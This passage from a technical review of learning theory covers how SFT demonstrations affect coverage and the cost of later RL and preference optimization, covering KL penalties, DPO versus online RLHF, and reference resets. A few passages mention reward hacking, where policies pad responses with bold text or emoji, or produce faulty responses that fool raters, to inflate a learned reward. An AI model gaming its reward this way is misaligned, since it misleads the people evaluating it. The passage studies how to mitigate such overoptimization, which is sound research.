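The guarantee weakens if no model in the class can match the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues give an example with only two models to choose from, one of which has a perfect coverage profile. Maximum likelihood still has at least a one-in-four chance of picking the other, however much data there is. A practical version of this problem occurred in their main graph experiment, where the coverage profile worsened while KL kept improving.

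The researchers first trained a transformer on three kinds of graph in equal proportion, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of two kinds. Each graph had four valid paths, and the demonstrator always took one of them. In 90% of the fine-tuning graphs, it chose between odd and even nodes by one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds apart, but this was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning. KL fell throughout the 50,000 steps, but coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both kinds about equally well. Coverage then worsened as the model fit the common kind more closely and the rarer kind less well.

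A simplified calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of graph and splits its probability between the two rules' paths. An even split underweights every demonstrated path by a factor of 2 and gives a KL of 0.69. A 90–10 split matches the proportions in the data and lowers KL to 0.33, but it underweights the path for the rarer kind of graph by a factor of 10, so the coverage profile at N = 5 rises from 0 to 10%.

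The loss of coverage in this example is modest, since 16 samples from the 90–10 model would still include the rarer path 81% of the time. But the mechanism matters for SFT because demonstration sets often mix common and rare ways of answering prompts that look alike to the model. In that case, a lower training loss isn't evidence that the model is a better starting point for RL.

Chen and colleagues propose a different way to choose among checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training. They compare each checkpoint with every other one and compute the share of held-out demonstrations to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. They then choose the checkpoint whose largest share is smallest. Unlike computing the coverage profile, this doesn't require knowing the demonstrator's true probabilities. In the graph experiment, checkpoints chosen this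 way had better pass@N than those chosen by KL.

### What exploration costs without coverage

The theory so far shows that demonstrations can supply coverage, but the explanation also requires that RL needs it. A clever enough algorithm might find good responses without coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that such an algorithm can reduce the feedback needed but not the computation.

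They study the KL-penalized objective with a reference policy that comes from pre-training or SFT. The feedback is a numerical reward from a program or a human labeler, and they note that their algorithms extend to preference comparisons. They count two costs separately: how often an algorithm asks for a reward, and how often it samples a response from a model. Their measure of coverage is the coverage coefficient, the largest value over all prompts and responses of

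π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where π_opt is the optimum of the penalized objective. In the worked example with β = 0.1, this ratio is about 21,500 for the wanted response when the reference gives it a probability of 0.000001. Under the 99–1 blend it drops to about 200.

Their lower bound applies to policies that reweight the reference using a linear function of d features. When d is large enough relative to 1/β and rewards lie between 0 and 1, any algorithm must either query rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples at least on the order of the coverage coefficient or exp(1/(2β)), whichever is smaller. The exponential term appears because a strong penalty keeps the optimal policy close to the reference, which makes it easier to find. With the β of 0.001 used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that term is e^500, too large to bring the bound down to a practical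 number of samples.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response, which an algorithm can find in only two ways. It can sample from the reference model until the response appears, which takes a number of draws roughly equal to the coverage coefficient. Or it can guess settings of the model's parameters until one favors that response, which takes a number of guesses that grows exponentially with d.

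An earlier algorithm called XPO adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. The amount of reward feedback it needs depends on d and the desired accuracy but not on coverage. However, nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture from complexity theory, that no algorithm can be efficient in both feedback and computation if it explores only with policies of the same form as the one being trained. A better training loss alone therefore cannot fix the problem.

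Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses more computation at sampling time instead. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference model but collects rewards for a pair only when the difference between the two responses' features is unlike those already scored. It then fits a reward model to these scores and uses it to filter further samples from the reference model. The number of rewards does not depend on the coverage coefficient, while the number of samples grows polynomially with it. Better coverage from SFT would therefore reduce the number of samples this algorithm needs, but not the number of rewards. Poor coverage can increase both for ordinary online DPO, which scores whatever the current policy produces.

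### The base-model barrier

Developers use policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO rather than SpannerSampling. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyze a simplified form of these methods in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. They call the model at the start of RL the "base model", but in their analysis it has already learned from prompts paired with correct responses, so it could equally be an SFT model.

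Their model chooses each of H tokens from a vocabulary of size k, using fixed features and a trainable linear layer. Every prompt has exactly one correct response, and a program gives reward 1 for that response and 0 for anything else. They also assume that some setting of the weights scores each correct token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ, given the correct tokens before it.

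The cost depends on α, the probability that the starting model gives to the correct response. On prompts where this is at least α, a variant of policy gradient reaches a success probability of 1 − ε with a number of reward queries of the order of

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

up to logarithmic factors. If α shrinks only polynomially with the length of the response, the cost is polynomial too. If the starting model does no better than choosing tokens at random, α is k^−H and the cost is exponential in H. For 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, 1/α is about 10¹⁹³.

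To extend this to all prompts together, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile. At level ε, it is roughly the probability of the correct response on the prompt at the bottom ε of the distribution. Suppose a model gives the correct response a probability above 0.01 on 95% of prompts and guesses at random on the other 5%. RL can then reduce the error rate to 10% with little training, because it doesn't need to solve the prompts where the model guesses. Reducing the error rate to 1% requires solving some of those prompts, and the amount of training needed becomes exponential.

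One version of their algorithm applies the blending idea directly by drawing training responses from an even mixture of the starting model and uniformly random text. Every response then has at least half the probability it has under either one. This bounds the penalty for poor coverage, but the bound is of order k^H, so random text is a poor substitute for a demonstrator.

They also prove matching lower bounds for any learner with the same access to the starting model and the reward, so the barrier is not specific to policy gradients. Another of their results complicates the coverage explanation, because it implies that in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed to help RL is nearly enough to make RL unnecessary. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) demonstrations, any learning method can leave the likelihood quantile at the level of random guessing. With somewhat more, ordinary supervised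 training already reaches an error of about ε without RL.

Real tasks evidently have a middle ground. DeepSeek's cold start, for instance, raised AIME accuracy, and RL then raised it further. The lower bound's assumptions probably explain the difference. A math problem usually has many acceptable derivations, and the bound concerns the hardest distribution of prompts, not a typical one. The theoretical result still shows that the benefit of demonstrations followed by RL depends on the task and cannot be derived from the training methods alone.

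The barrier disappears if the learner receives an accurate reward after every token, such as one from a process reward model. The learner can then find the correct response one token at a time, and the worst-case search grows with H · k, or 4,096 in the example above, instead of k^H. Foster and colleagues find a similar gain for step-by-step exploration. A reference that underweights each token of a response by a factor of 2 underweights the whole response by 2^H, but under additional assumptions only the per-token factor matters. Both results require more than current checkers usually provide. For example, a program that compares final answers cannot score an unfinished derivation.

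Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the barrier on synthetic data with 32 clusters of prompts, 128-token responses and a vocabulary of 32. After supervised training, the model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² on four of the clusters. The average on those four stayed at zero during 4,000 steps of policy gradient with a reward for the final response only, but rose with a reward at every token.

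They also compared Qwen3-8B, an openly released model, with its version before post-training, taking 64 samples for each of 500 math problems. The post-trained model had higher success rates over most of the distribution, but both models scored zero on the hardest problems. This is weaker evidence because Qwen3-8B's post-training was not a controlled run of outcome-based RL, and because a score of zero can mean that success is rare rather than impossible. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 samples.

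### The demonstrations must contain the behavior

All the positive results above either measure coverage against whatever the demonstrations contain or assume it. Chen and colleagues write that there is "little hope" of covering a task unless the data distribution covers it. They also show that if 10% of the demonstrator's responses to each prompt are correct, a model's coverage profile against the correct responses, at 10 times the sampling budget, is at most 10 times its profile against all the demonstrator's responses. A model that misses 0.1% of the demonstrator's responses therefore misses at most 1% of the correct ones at the larger budget. If only 0.1% of the demonstrator's responses are correct, the multiplier is 1,000 and the guarantee disappears, because the missed responses could be exactly the correct ones, as with response B.

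Chen and colleagues point out that when only the final answer counts, it is enough for the model to cover that answer, by any chain of reasoning, which can be much easier than covering the demonstrator's full responses. The demonstrations therefore do not need to contain the exact text that RL will later reward. The theory also assumes that SFT and later training draw prompts from the same distribution, and a mismatch adds a further factor to the bounds. Demonstrations on algebra prompts, for example, do not guarantee coverage on geometry prompts.

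The guarantees bound only how much of the demonstrator the new model misses, not how much of the old model it loses. The 99–1 blend bounded both, but maximum likelihood on the demonstrations alone does not. If the old model could solve a problem in a way that no demonstration shows, SFT could remove that solution entirely without violating these theorems.

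## Theory: how much preference data better coverage saves

The previous results mostly concern finding good responses when there is already a way to grade them. In preference optimization, the reward must first be learned from people's comparisons, which are expensive. Coverage matters because the reference policy generates the responses that people compare. If those responses never vary in some quality, the comparisons contain no information about how much people value it.

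### Collecting comparisons in two rounds

Zhao and colleagues analyze an algorithm for the KL-penalized objective that collects comparisons in two rounds:

1. It samples m prompts, draws two responses to each from the reference policy, and asks which response people prefer.
2. It fits a reward model R to these comparisons and tilts the reference by it, which gives an intermediate policy proportional to π_ref · exp(ηR), where η = 1/β.
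3. It samples n more prompts, draws two responses to each from the intermediate policy, and asks for preferences again.
4. It refits the reward model to all m + n comparisons and tilts the original reference by the result.

Zhao and colleagues assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the algorithm can compute each tilted policy exactly. The final policy then comes within about ε of the best possible value of the penalized objective, using a number of comparisons of the order of

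max(η²D², η/ε) · log N

N is a covering number, the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate closely. D² is the feature coverage coefficient.

The η²D² term is the number of comparisons needed in round one. After m comparisons, the squared error of the fitted reward, averaged over the reference's own samples, is about 1/m. The squared error on any one response is at most D² times this average, so the worst squared error is about D²/m. The error on every response must be below 1/η so that it changes the weight exp(ηR) by at most a factor of e. Setting D²/m equal to 1/η² gives m = η²D².

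With errors this small, no response is more than e⁴ (about 55) times more likely under the optimal policy than under the intermediate one. Round two therefore samples the kinds of responses that matter for the final policy, and the number of comparisons it needs doesn't depend on D². The KL penalty reduces that number further. With the penalty, the loss is at most η times the average squared reward error, whereas the usual analysis without a penalty bounds the loss by the size of the error itself. The squared error falls as 1/n, so reaching a loss of ε takes about η/ε comparisons instead of about 1/ε².

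The table shows the result for η = 10 (β = 0.1) and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and the log factor.

| D² | Round one (η²D²) | Round two (η/ε) | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Lowering D² from 500 to 50 saves 90% of the comparisons, but lowering it further below 10 saves almost nothing because round two then accounts for most of them. Coverage matters more when the penalty is weaker (larger η), because the number of comparisons needed grows with η² in round one but only with η in round two. At η = 100 and D² = 50, round one needs 500,000 comparisons and round two needs 10,000.

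The ratios in the table are more informative than the totals, which omit factors such as e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is already 148 at B = 5. It appears because people almost always choose the better response when the rewards are far apart, so the gap is hard to estimate from their choices.

D² also cannot be below d when the reward is linear in d independent features, because D² is the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, which averages exactly d over the reference's own samples. Zhao and colleagues note that a well-chosen reference can come within a constant factor of this minimum. Because of this minimum, a D² of 5 is possible only if at most five features determine the reward. Reward models for language probably depend on many more, in which case round one would usually account for most of the preference data.

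The formula gives a sufficient number of comparisons, which may be more than necessary. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the η/ε term when ε is small, but they do not prove that every algorithm needs the η²D² term. Choosing which responses to score, as Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling does, might reduce that term.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with five possible responses and a reference that chose among them at random. The final policy was much better when half the comparisons used the intermediate policy's responses than when all of them used the reference's. This supports the second round of sampling, but the test did not vary the reference's coverage.

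### How narrow demonstrations can raise the cost

D² is low when the reference's responses vary in every way that might affect the reward. SFT can reduce this variation even as it makes good answers more likely.

The preference version of D² makes this problem worse. Comparisons show only differences between responses to the same prompt, so Zhao and colleagues replace the average squared disagreement between two candidate rewards with the variance of their disagreement among responses to each prompt. They also ignore any disagreement that is constant for a prompt. If two candidate rewards disagree only about the value of tables, and a share p of the responses to every prompt contains a table, D² is at least 1/(4p(1 − p)).

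Suppose SFT raises the probability of an optimal answer from 0.001 to 0.5 on every prompt, which improves response coverage from 1,000 to 2. Suppose also that the demonstrations contain few tables, so the share of responses with a table falls from 20% to 0.1%. The minimum D² then rises from about 1.6 to about 250. At η = 10, this raises the minimum number of comparisons for round one from about 160 to about 25,000.

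Demonstrations that teach one fixed style for each kind of prompt can raise D² even if the dataset as a whole looks diverse. For example, if a model almost always uses tables for questions about data and almost never for anything else, tables may be common overall, but people will rarely compare a response with a table to one without.

Leaving the value of tables uncertain is risky because the policy will be optimized for the reward model's estimate, whether or not it is right. Zhao and colleagues mention policies that fill their responses with bold text or emoji to get a higher learned reward. However, because D² is a worst case, a high D² may reflect a feature that people do not care about and that the reward model happens to score correctly.

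### Why DPO needs broader coverage than online RLHF

Many pipelines collect comparisons only once, then run either DPO, or PPO with a learned reward model. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare what the two methods require of the reference policy. They call PPO online because the policy keeps generating new responses, although only the reward model scores them.

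Song and colleagues define global coverage as the existence of a constant C such that, for every policy π, prompt x and response y,

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C.

For any given response, there is a policy that always produces it, so this requires the reference to give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires the same inequality only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

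Their proof that local coverage is not enough for DPO uses three responses, only two of which the reference produces. Suppose β = 0.1 and the rewards that the DPO policy implies for those two responses are both too low by 0.01. Each response then gets e^(−0.1), about 90%, of the probability it has in the optimal policy. The remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third response, which never appeared in the data. The reference gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is negative infinity.

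A language model never assigns a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the damage is finite. If the reference gave the third response a probability of one in a billion, the KL penalty would be about 0.17 reward points. But the DPO loss is calculated only on the collected pairs, so nothing in it would push the policy's probability of the third response back down. In online RLHF, the policy samples that response, and the KL penalty then discourages it.

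Song and colleagues prove that online RLHF needs only local coverage if the reward model's outputs are bounded. If they lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. The policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to the local coverage constant times the square root of the average squared reward error on the reference's samples. DPO has the same guarantee, but with the global coverage constant instead.

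For free-form text, SFT cannot make the global constant small. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰¹ possible responses of 200 tokens, so any reference model gives at least one of them a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰¹ or less. The guarantee for DPO is therefore useless unless the model's structure limits which policies training can reach. Song and colleagues show that such structure can help. In their linear model, DPO can correctly raise the probability of the best response even if it is missing from the preference pairs, provided that the responses in the pairs cover its features.

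These results suggest that SFT before DPO should preserve variety, and that the comparison pairs should include the kinds of responses the policy might drift toward. They also suggest that before online RLHF, bringing good responses within the KL budget matters more, and the reference doesn't need to cover responses far outside it. Narrow but good demonstrations are therefore less risky before online RLHF than before DPO, although they can still make the reward harder to learn.

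Local coverage can also be poor. Song and colleagues note that a policy with a moderate KL divergence from the reference can still give a response exponentially more probability than the reference does. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and a policy within it could give half its probability to a response that the reference makes about e⁴⁰ times less likely. Zhao and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee under local coverage from about C²/ε² to about Cη/ε, where C is the local constant. At C = 50, η = 10 and ε = 0.01, the number falls from 25 million to 50,000.

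Song and colleagues tested the role of the missing penalty by building HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty calculated on the policy's own samples. They used comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarization data, and GPT-4 judged the results. At 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. At 1.4 billion, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. This suggests that the missing penalty matters, but the experiment did not test different amounts of SFT coverage.

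### How BRIDGE uses demonstrations to narrow the search

None of these bounds includes the number of demonstrations, but *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) derives one that does. The paper studies control tasks, where a policy acts in an environment and people compare trajectories (sequences of states and actions) instead of text responses.

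Their algorithm, BRIDGE, fits a policy to n expert trajectories by maximum likelihood, as SFT does, and also fits a model of how actions change the environment. It then keeps only policies whose distribution over trajectories is close in Hellinger distance to that of the fitted policy. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two deterministic policies in the same environment, its square is the probability that a trajectory reaches a state where they would act differently.

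The radius of this set shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and Macuglia and colleagues prove that the set contains the expert's policy with high probability. BRIDGE then makes T preference queries. For each query, it picks the two policies in the set whose comparison should be most informative, runs each once, and gets a preference between the two trajectories. It then updates its reward estimate and drops any policy that is worse than another by more than the remaining uncertainty.

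Macuglia and colleagues measure the cost as regret. In each round, this is how far the two chosen policies fall below the best policy on average, and the total regret is the sum over all T rounds. Up to constants and log factors, it is at most

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ_min)

γ_min is the lowest probability with which the expert visits any state–action pair that it visits at all. For T = 1,000 and γ_min = 0.01, the bound without constants is:

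| Demonstrations (n) | √T · √log(1 + T/n) | √T / √(n · γ_min) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.0 | 31.6 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 26.3 | 10.0 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 13 |

Using a hundred times as many demonstrations lowers the bound by a factor of about six. The bound falls because the set of policies is smaller. The average features of any two policies in it differ by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, so choosing the wrong one does less harm.

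Macuglia and colleagues measured how quickly the set shrinks in a four-by-four grid world, where an agent moves toward a goal. They also replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones. The table gives the percentage of policies that remained in the set.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
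| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

With clean data, using 100 times as many demonstrations made the set about 12 times smaller. When 10% of the actions were random, increasing the number of demonstrations from 80 to 1,000 made almost no difference, so the quality of the demonstrations limited how much adding more could help.

They also compared BRIDGE with imitation alone and with an online preference learner on four tasks: a five-state problem with 2 demonstrations, the grid world with 10, a simulated robot arm with 20 and a simulated four-legged robot with 30. BRIDGE had lower regret than both on all four. The preferences came from the tasks' true rewards, not from people.

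The comparison with the online learner mainly tests BRIDGE's filtering step. In the grid world, the online learner searched 1,000 policies, and BRIDGE kept fewer than 50 of them. In the robot tasks, the researchers created all the candidate policies by adding noise to the imitated one, so the online learner also benefited from the demonstrations it was supposed to work without.

### What if the demonstrator is not optimal?

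BRIDGE's regret bound falls to zero as the number of demonstrations grows because the theory assumes the expert's policy is the best. With unlimited demonstrations, imitation alone would recover that policy, and preference data would add nothing.

Real demonstrators are rarely optimal. Stiennon and colleagues' evaluators preferred an optimized model's summaries to the Reddit users' own more than half the time. If the expert is suboptimal, more demonstrations can eventually do harm, because the set shrinks around the expert's policy and excludes better ones. BRIDGE searches only within the set, so no number of comparisons can then recover them. When Macuglia and colleagues made the radius too small on the robot arm, the set similarly excluded the best policies, and further comparisons could not remove the remaining regret.

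The quality of the demonstrator also explains why BRIDGE benefits from a narrow set while Zhao and colleagues' algorithm benefits from varied responses. If the best policy is close to the demonstrator's, there is little left to learn, and a narrow search saves comparisons. But people need to compare varied responses to identify better policies that lie further away. Neither bound provides a way to check in advance how good the demonstrations are.

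BRIDGE's guarantee also does not carry over directly to language models. The γ_min term would disappear, because it comes from learning how the environment behaves, and in text an action just adds a token. But the radius grows with the square root of the number of states, and every possible beginning of a response is a separate state. With around 10⁹⁰¹ states, the radius would be far above 1, the largest possible Hellinger distance, so the set would exclude nothing. A useful bound would have to account for how language models generalize across similar text.

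### What RL adds when judging is easier than generating

In BRIDGE's theory, preference data add nothing once demonstrations are unlimited. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study what later RL adds when data are limited.

Swamy and colleagues start from the observation that RLHF has no more information about preferences than DPO does, because a reward model learns only from the recorded comparisons and generating new responses adds no human judgments. They prove that the two methods produce the same policy, regardless of coverage, if policies and reward models can represent the same reward functions, training finds the exact optimum, and the model class contains the resulting policy. This result is compatible with Song and colleagues' result, because Song's counterexample relies on a small fitting error.

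In practice, the methods perform differently. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarization data, using ordinary DPO and an online version. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both versions started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same human comparisons and number of updates. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same when both versions used smaller fractions of the comparisons.

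Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to this gap but doubt that it fully explains it. For example, HyPO adds the KL penalty that DPO lacks but still performs worse than PPO. They propose that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A fairly simple reward model can then be trained on the comparisons, and RL has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, rather than all policies as DPO does.

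Two findings support this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than the rewards implied by DPO policies did.

The account also implies that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which makes them much easier to write, and the advantage fell to about 1 percentage point. But coverage could also explain this result. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows only about a billion two-token responses, so a reference model can cover them far better than it can cover full summaries.

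Another test is harder to explain by coverage. The researchers kept full-length summaries but scored them by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. To estimate this score without seeing the reference, a reward model has to predict roughly what the reference contains, which is about as hard as writing it. Online training did not improve on DPO in this test, although the space of possible responses was as large as before.

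On this account, the advantage of online training would also disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the policy would eventually learn everything from them directly. SFT has the same difficulty as DPO, since the policy must again learn to generate responses without the help of a simpler reward model. A set of demonstrations could therefore be too small to teach a model which response is best but still be useful before RL, if it makes good responses common enough for a reward model to identify.

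## Theory: anchoring to the reference during optimization

After SFT, the coverage a model keeps depends partly on how close later training holds it to its reference policy. Holding it close protects against errors in a learned reward but limits how much the probability of rare good responses can increase. Recent theoretical work proposes changing this anchor by adding an SFT loss to preference optimization or by updating the reference along with the policy.

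### A reward model with one error

Suppose a learned reward model gives a reward of 1 to the only wanted response to a prompt, mistakenly gives 2 to a faulty response, and gives 0 to all others. With β = 0.1, the penalized optimum multiplies the wanted response's probability relative to those other responses by about 22,000, and the faulty response's by about 485 million.

| Reference | Wanted response, before | Faulty response, before | Wanted response, optimum | Faulty response, optimum |
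|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| Narrow | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 | 2.2% | 0.05% |

The narrow reference almost eliminates the faulty response, but it also holds the desired response at about 2%, because anchoring keeps responses rare if the reference gives them low probability, whether they are good or bad.

Adjusting β doesn't solve the problem. The wanted response's share peaks at one third with both the broad reference (at β ≈ 0.14) and the narrow one (at β ≈ 0.07). Lowering β further shifts probability to the faulty response, and raising it shifts probability to the ordinary responses.

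A more selective reference solves this problem. If the reference gives the wanted response a probability of 0.001 and the faulty one 10⁻¹², the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the wanted response 95.7% and the faulty one 0.002%. Demonstrations therefore help most when they raise the probability of good responses but not of responses that exploit the reward model. Developers rarely know in advance which responses will exploit it.

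### Keeping an SFT loss during preference optimization

A model can also continue to imitate good responses during preference optimization. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) justifies this practice theoretically for training on a fixed set of human comparisons. The danger in this setting is that the fitted reward can be much too high for responses that the comparisons cover poorly.

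Their solution is to be pessimistic about rewards. For each policy π, they look for the reward function r that minimizes

λ · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r)

L(r) is the reward model's usual loss on the comparisons, E_base averages over the responses of a baseline policy, and λ is a weight. Liu and colleagues write η for λ, but their η is not 1/β. The algorithm then picks the policy for which this minimum is highest. If the comparisons contain no evidence about a faulty response, lowering its reward doesn't worsen L(r), so the minimization lowers that reward and the algorithm no longer favors the response. The baseline term is included because comparisons determine only differences between rewards.

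Finding the worst reward function for every policy would be impractical. Under regularity conditions on the class of reward functions, however, one can reverse the order and first find the best policy for each reward function. That policy is the reference tilted by the reward, π_r. Substituting it into the formula leaves

λβ · E_base[ −log π_r(y | x) ] + DPO loss

The first term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the comparison data as the baseline, so their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), amounts to DPO plus a small SFT loss on those responses.

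Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π that stays within the reference's support. With n comparisons, the trained policy's true average reward falls short of π's by at most

[ c · (C² + 1) + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / √n

with high probability. The factor c depends on the richness of the reward class and grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. C is the partial coverage coefficient. For each candidate reward function, one takes its average error when comparing π's responses with the baseline's and divides by its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the dataset. C is the largest such ratio, and the guarantee assumes that it is finite. The data must therefore cover the policy π that one hopes to match, but they don't have to cover every bad response. The guarantee for DPO alone, by contrast, needs Song and colleagues' global coverage.

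A narrower reference can increase C² far more than the KL term. Suppose π always gives one wanted response. If the reference's probability of giving that response falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the KL divergence of π from the reference only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. But if the reference also generated the pairs that people compared, the share of pairs containing the response falls from about one in 500 to one in 500,000. A reward function that is wrong only about that response then makes C² at least 500 in the first case and 500,000 in the second. Better demonstrations would therefore help mainly by putting good responses into the comparisons.

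The guarantee also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. Pessimism lowers rewards that the data do not support, so it does not protect against a faulty response that also fooled the people making the choices.

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two SFT models with about 7 billion parameters. During ordinary DPO, the probability of the preferred responses fell substantially, and the SFT loss reduced this drop. The gains in quality were small. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO had win rates of 56% and 54% against DPO on 150 held-out prompts each, too few to rule out chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

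The SFT loss also penalizes the policy for making a preferred response much less likely, which the KL penalty barely does. Suppose the reference gives a preferred response a probability of 0.001 and training lowers it to 0.000001. The SFT loss on that response rises by 6.9, but the KL divergence from the reference rises by less than 0.001, because KL averages over the responses the policy now generates. Lambert describes the difference as two directions of KL. SFT penalizes a model for failing to cover the data, whereas the RL penalty applies only where the policy places probability. However, the SFT loss protects only responses in the dataset, and the KL penalty does little to stop other good responses from becoming very unlikely.

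### How coverage can collapse while reward rises

Coverage can disappear even when every reward is correct. Huang and colleagues' example has a single prompt, known rewards and exact gradients, so neither sampling noise nor a bad reward model can explain the lost coverage. Their setting is closer to RL with checkable rewards than to preference optimization, because the algorithm uses numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

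The construction depends on a target accuracy ε, which is at most 1/64:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε failures | 0 | 1/2 in total, shared equally |

The starting model has a response coverage of 6, which is very good. Sixteen samples from it would include the best response 95% of the time.

The model has one adjustable score, or logit, for each response. It is trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on. Without a penalty, each step changes a response's logit in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average.

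At ε = 0.01, the average reward starts at 0.49. The gradient is 0.085 for the best response and 0.16 for the runner-up, so the runner-up's logit rises almost twice as fast, only because the model gives that response more often. Each failure has a probability of only 0.005, so its logit hardly moves. The failures lose probability mainly because the runner-up's logit keeps rising, which eventually displaces the best response as well. Average reward rises throughout because probability moves from failures to a nearly optimal response.

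Without a penalty, the best response starts to catch up with the runner-up only when the failures' total probability is below about 6ε times the best response's probability. By then the best response has a tiny probability and a tiny gradient. Reward plateaus for a long time while the best response slowly recovers.

### Why a penalty toward the starting model does not prevent it

A strong KL penalty toward the starting model would keep the runner-up common even at the optimum, although that model gives the best response a probability of 1/6. The starting model gives the runner-up twice that probability, and the rewards differ by only 3ε. Huang and colleagues show that reaching and keeping an accuracy of ε requires β to be at most about 2.2ε, or 0.022 at ε = 0.01.

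At that strength, the penalty for losing the best response is tiny. If the policy dropped that response entirely and spread its probability proportionally over the others, the KL divergence would be 0.18 and the penalty would be 0.004 reward points. The penalty's gradient on a response also shrinks as the response becomes less probable, so the penalty noticeably counteracts the decline only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

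The theorem holds for every penalty strength and for any fixed learning rate up to 0.2. If the policy stays within ε of the best reward from step T onward, then at some earlier step its response coverage was between e^(1/(4√ε))/7 and 3e^(1/(4√ε)). With learning rate α, T is at least e^(1/(4√ε))/(630α√ε). The bound without a penalty is larger still. At a learning rate of 0.2, the numbers are:

| ε | Response coverage at some step | Minimum steps with any penalty | Minimum steps without one |
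|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 to 37 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 390 to 8,100 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ to 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 5.7 × 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁷⁰ |

The bound is almost uninformative at ε = 0.01 and becomes severe only when ε is very small. The stalled policy also earns a reward close to 1 − 3ε, so at ε = 0.001 it loses only about 0.003. The theorem therefore proves that good initial coverage can collapse, but not that the collapse greatly reduces reward.

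Huang and colleagues also ran a version with a larger gap, in which the runner-up earns a reward of 0.8 and the best response starts with probability 1/16. With β = 0.042, REINFORCE still reached an average reward of 0.99, but it took 7,364 steps and included a long plateau near the runner-up's reward. Huang and colleagues expect collapse to persist with the sampling noise and shared weights of real training, but they do not test this on a language model.

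### Resetting the reference

The penalty to a fixed reference has to be weak because it has to permit the whole journey from the starting model to a near-optimal policy. Reference resets divide that journey into short stages:

1. Use the starting model as the first reference.
2. Train the policy on reward minus a strong KL penalty toward the current reference, until it is close to the optimum of that penalized problem.
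3. Make the resulting policy the new reference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Huang and colleagues call this procedure Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. Because the penalty is strong, the policy never moves far within a stage, so the best response cannot lose much probability before the stage ends. If each stage reaches its exact optimum, then after t stages the policy is proportional to

π_start(y | x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β)

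The best response gets the largest factor in every stage, so its probability never falls. After t stages, the policy is also exactly the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty of β/t. Resetting the reference therefore doesn't change which policies are reachable in principle, but it keeps training from passing through policies that give the best response almost no probability.

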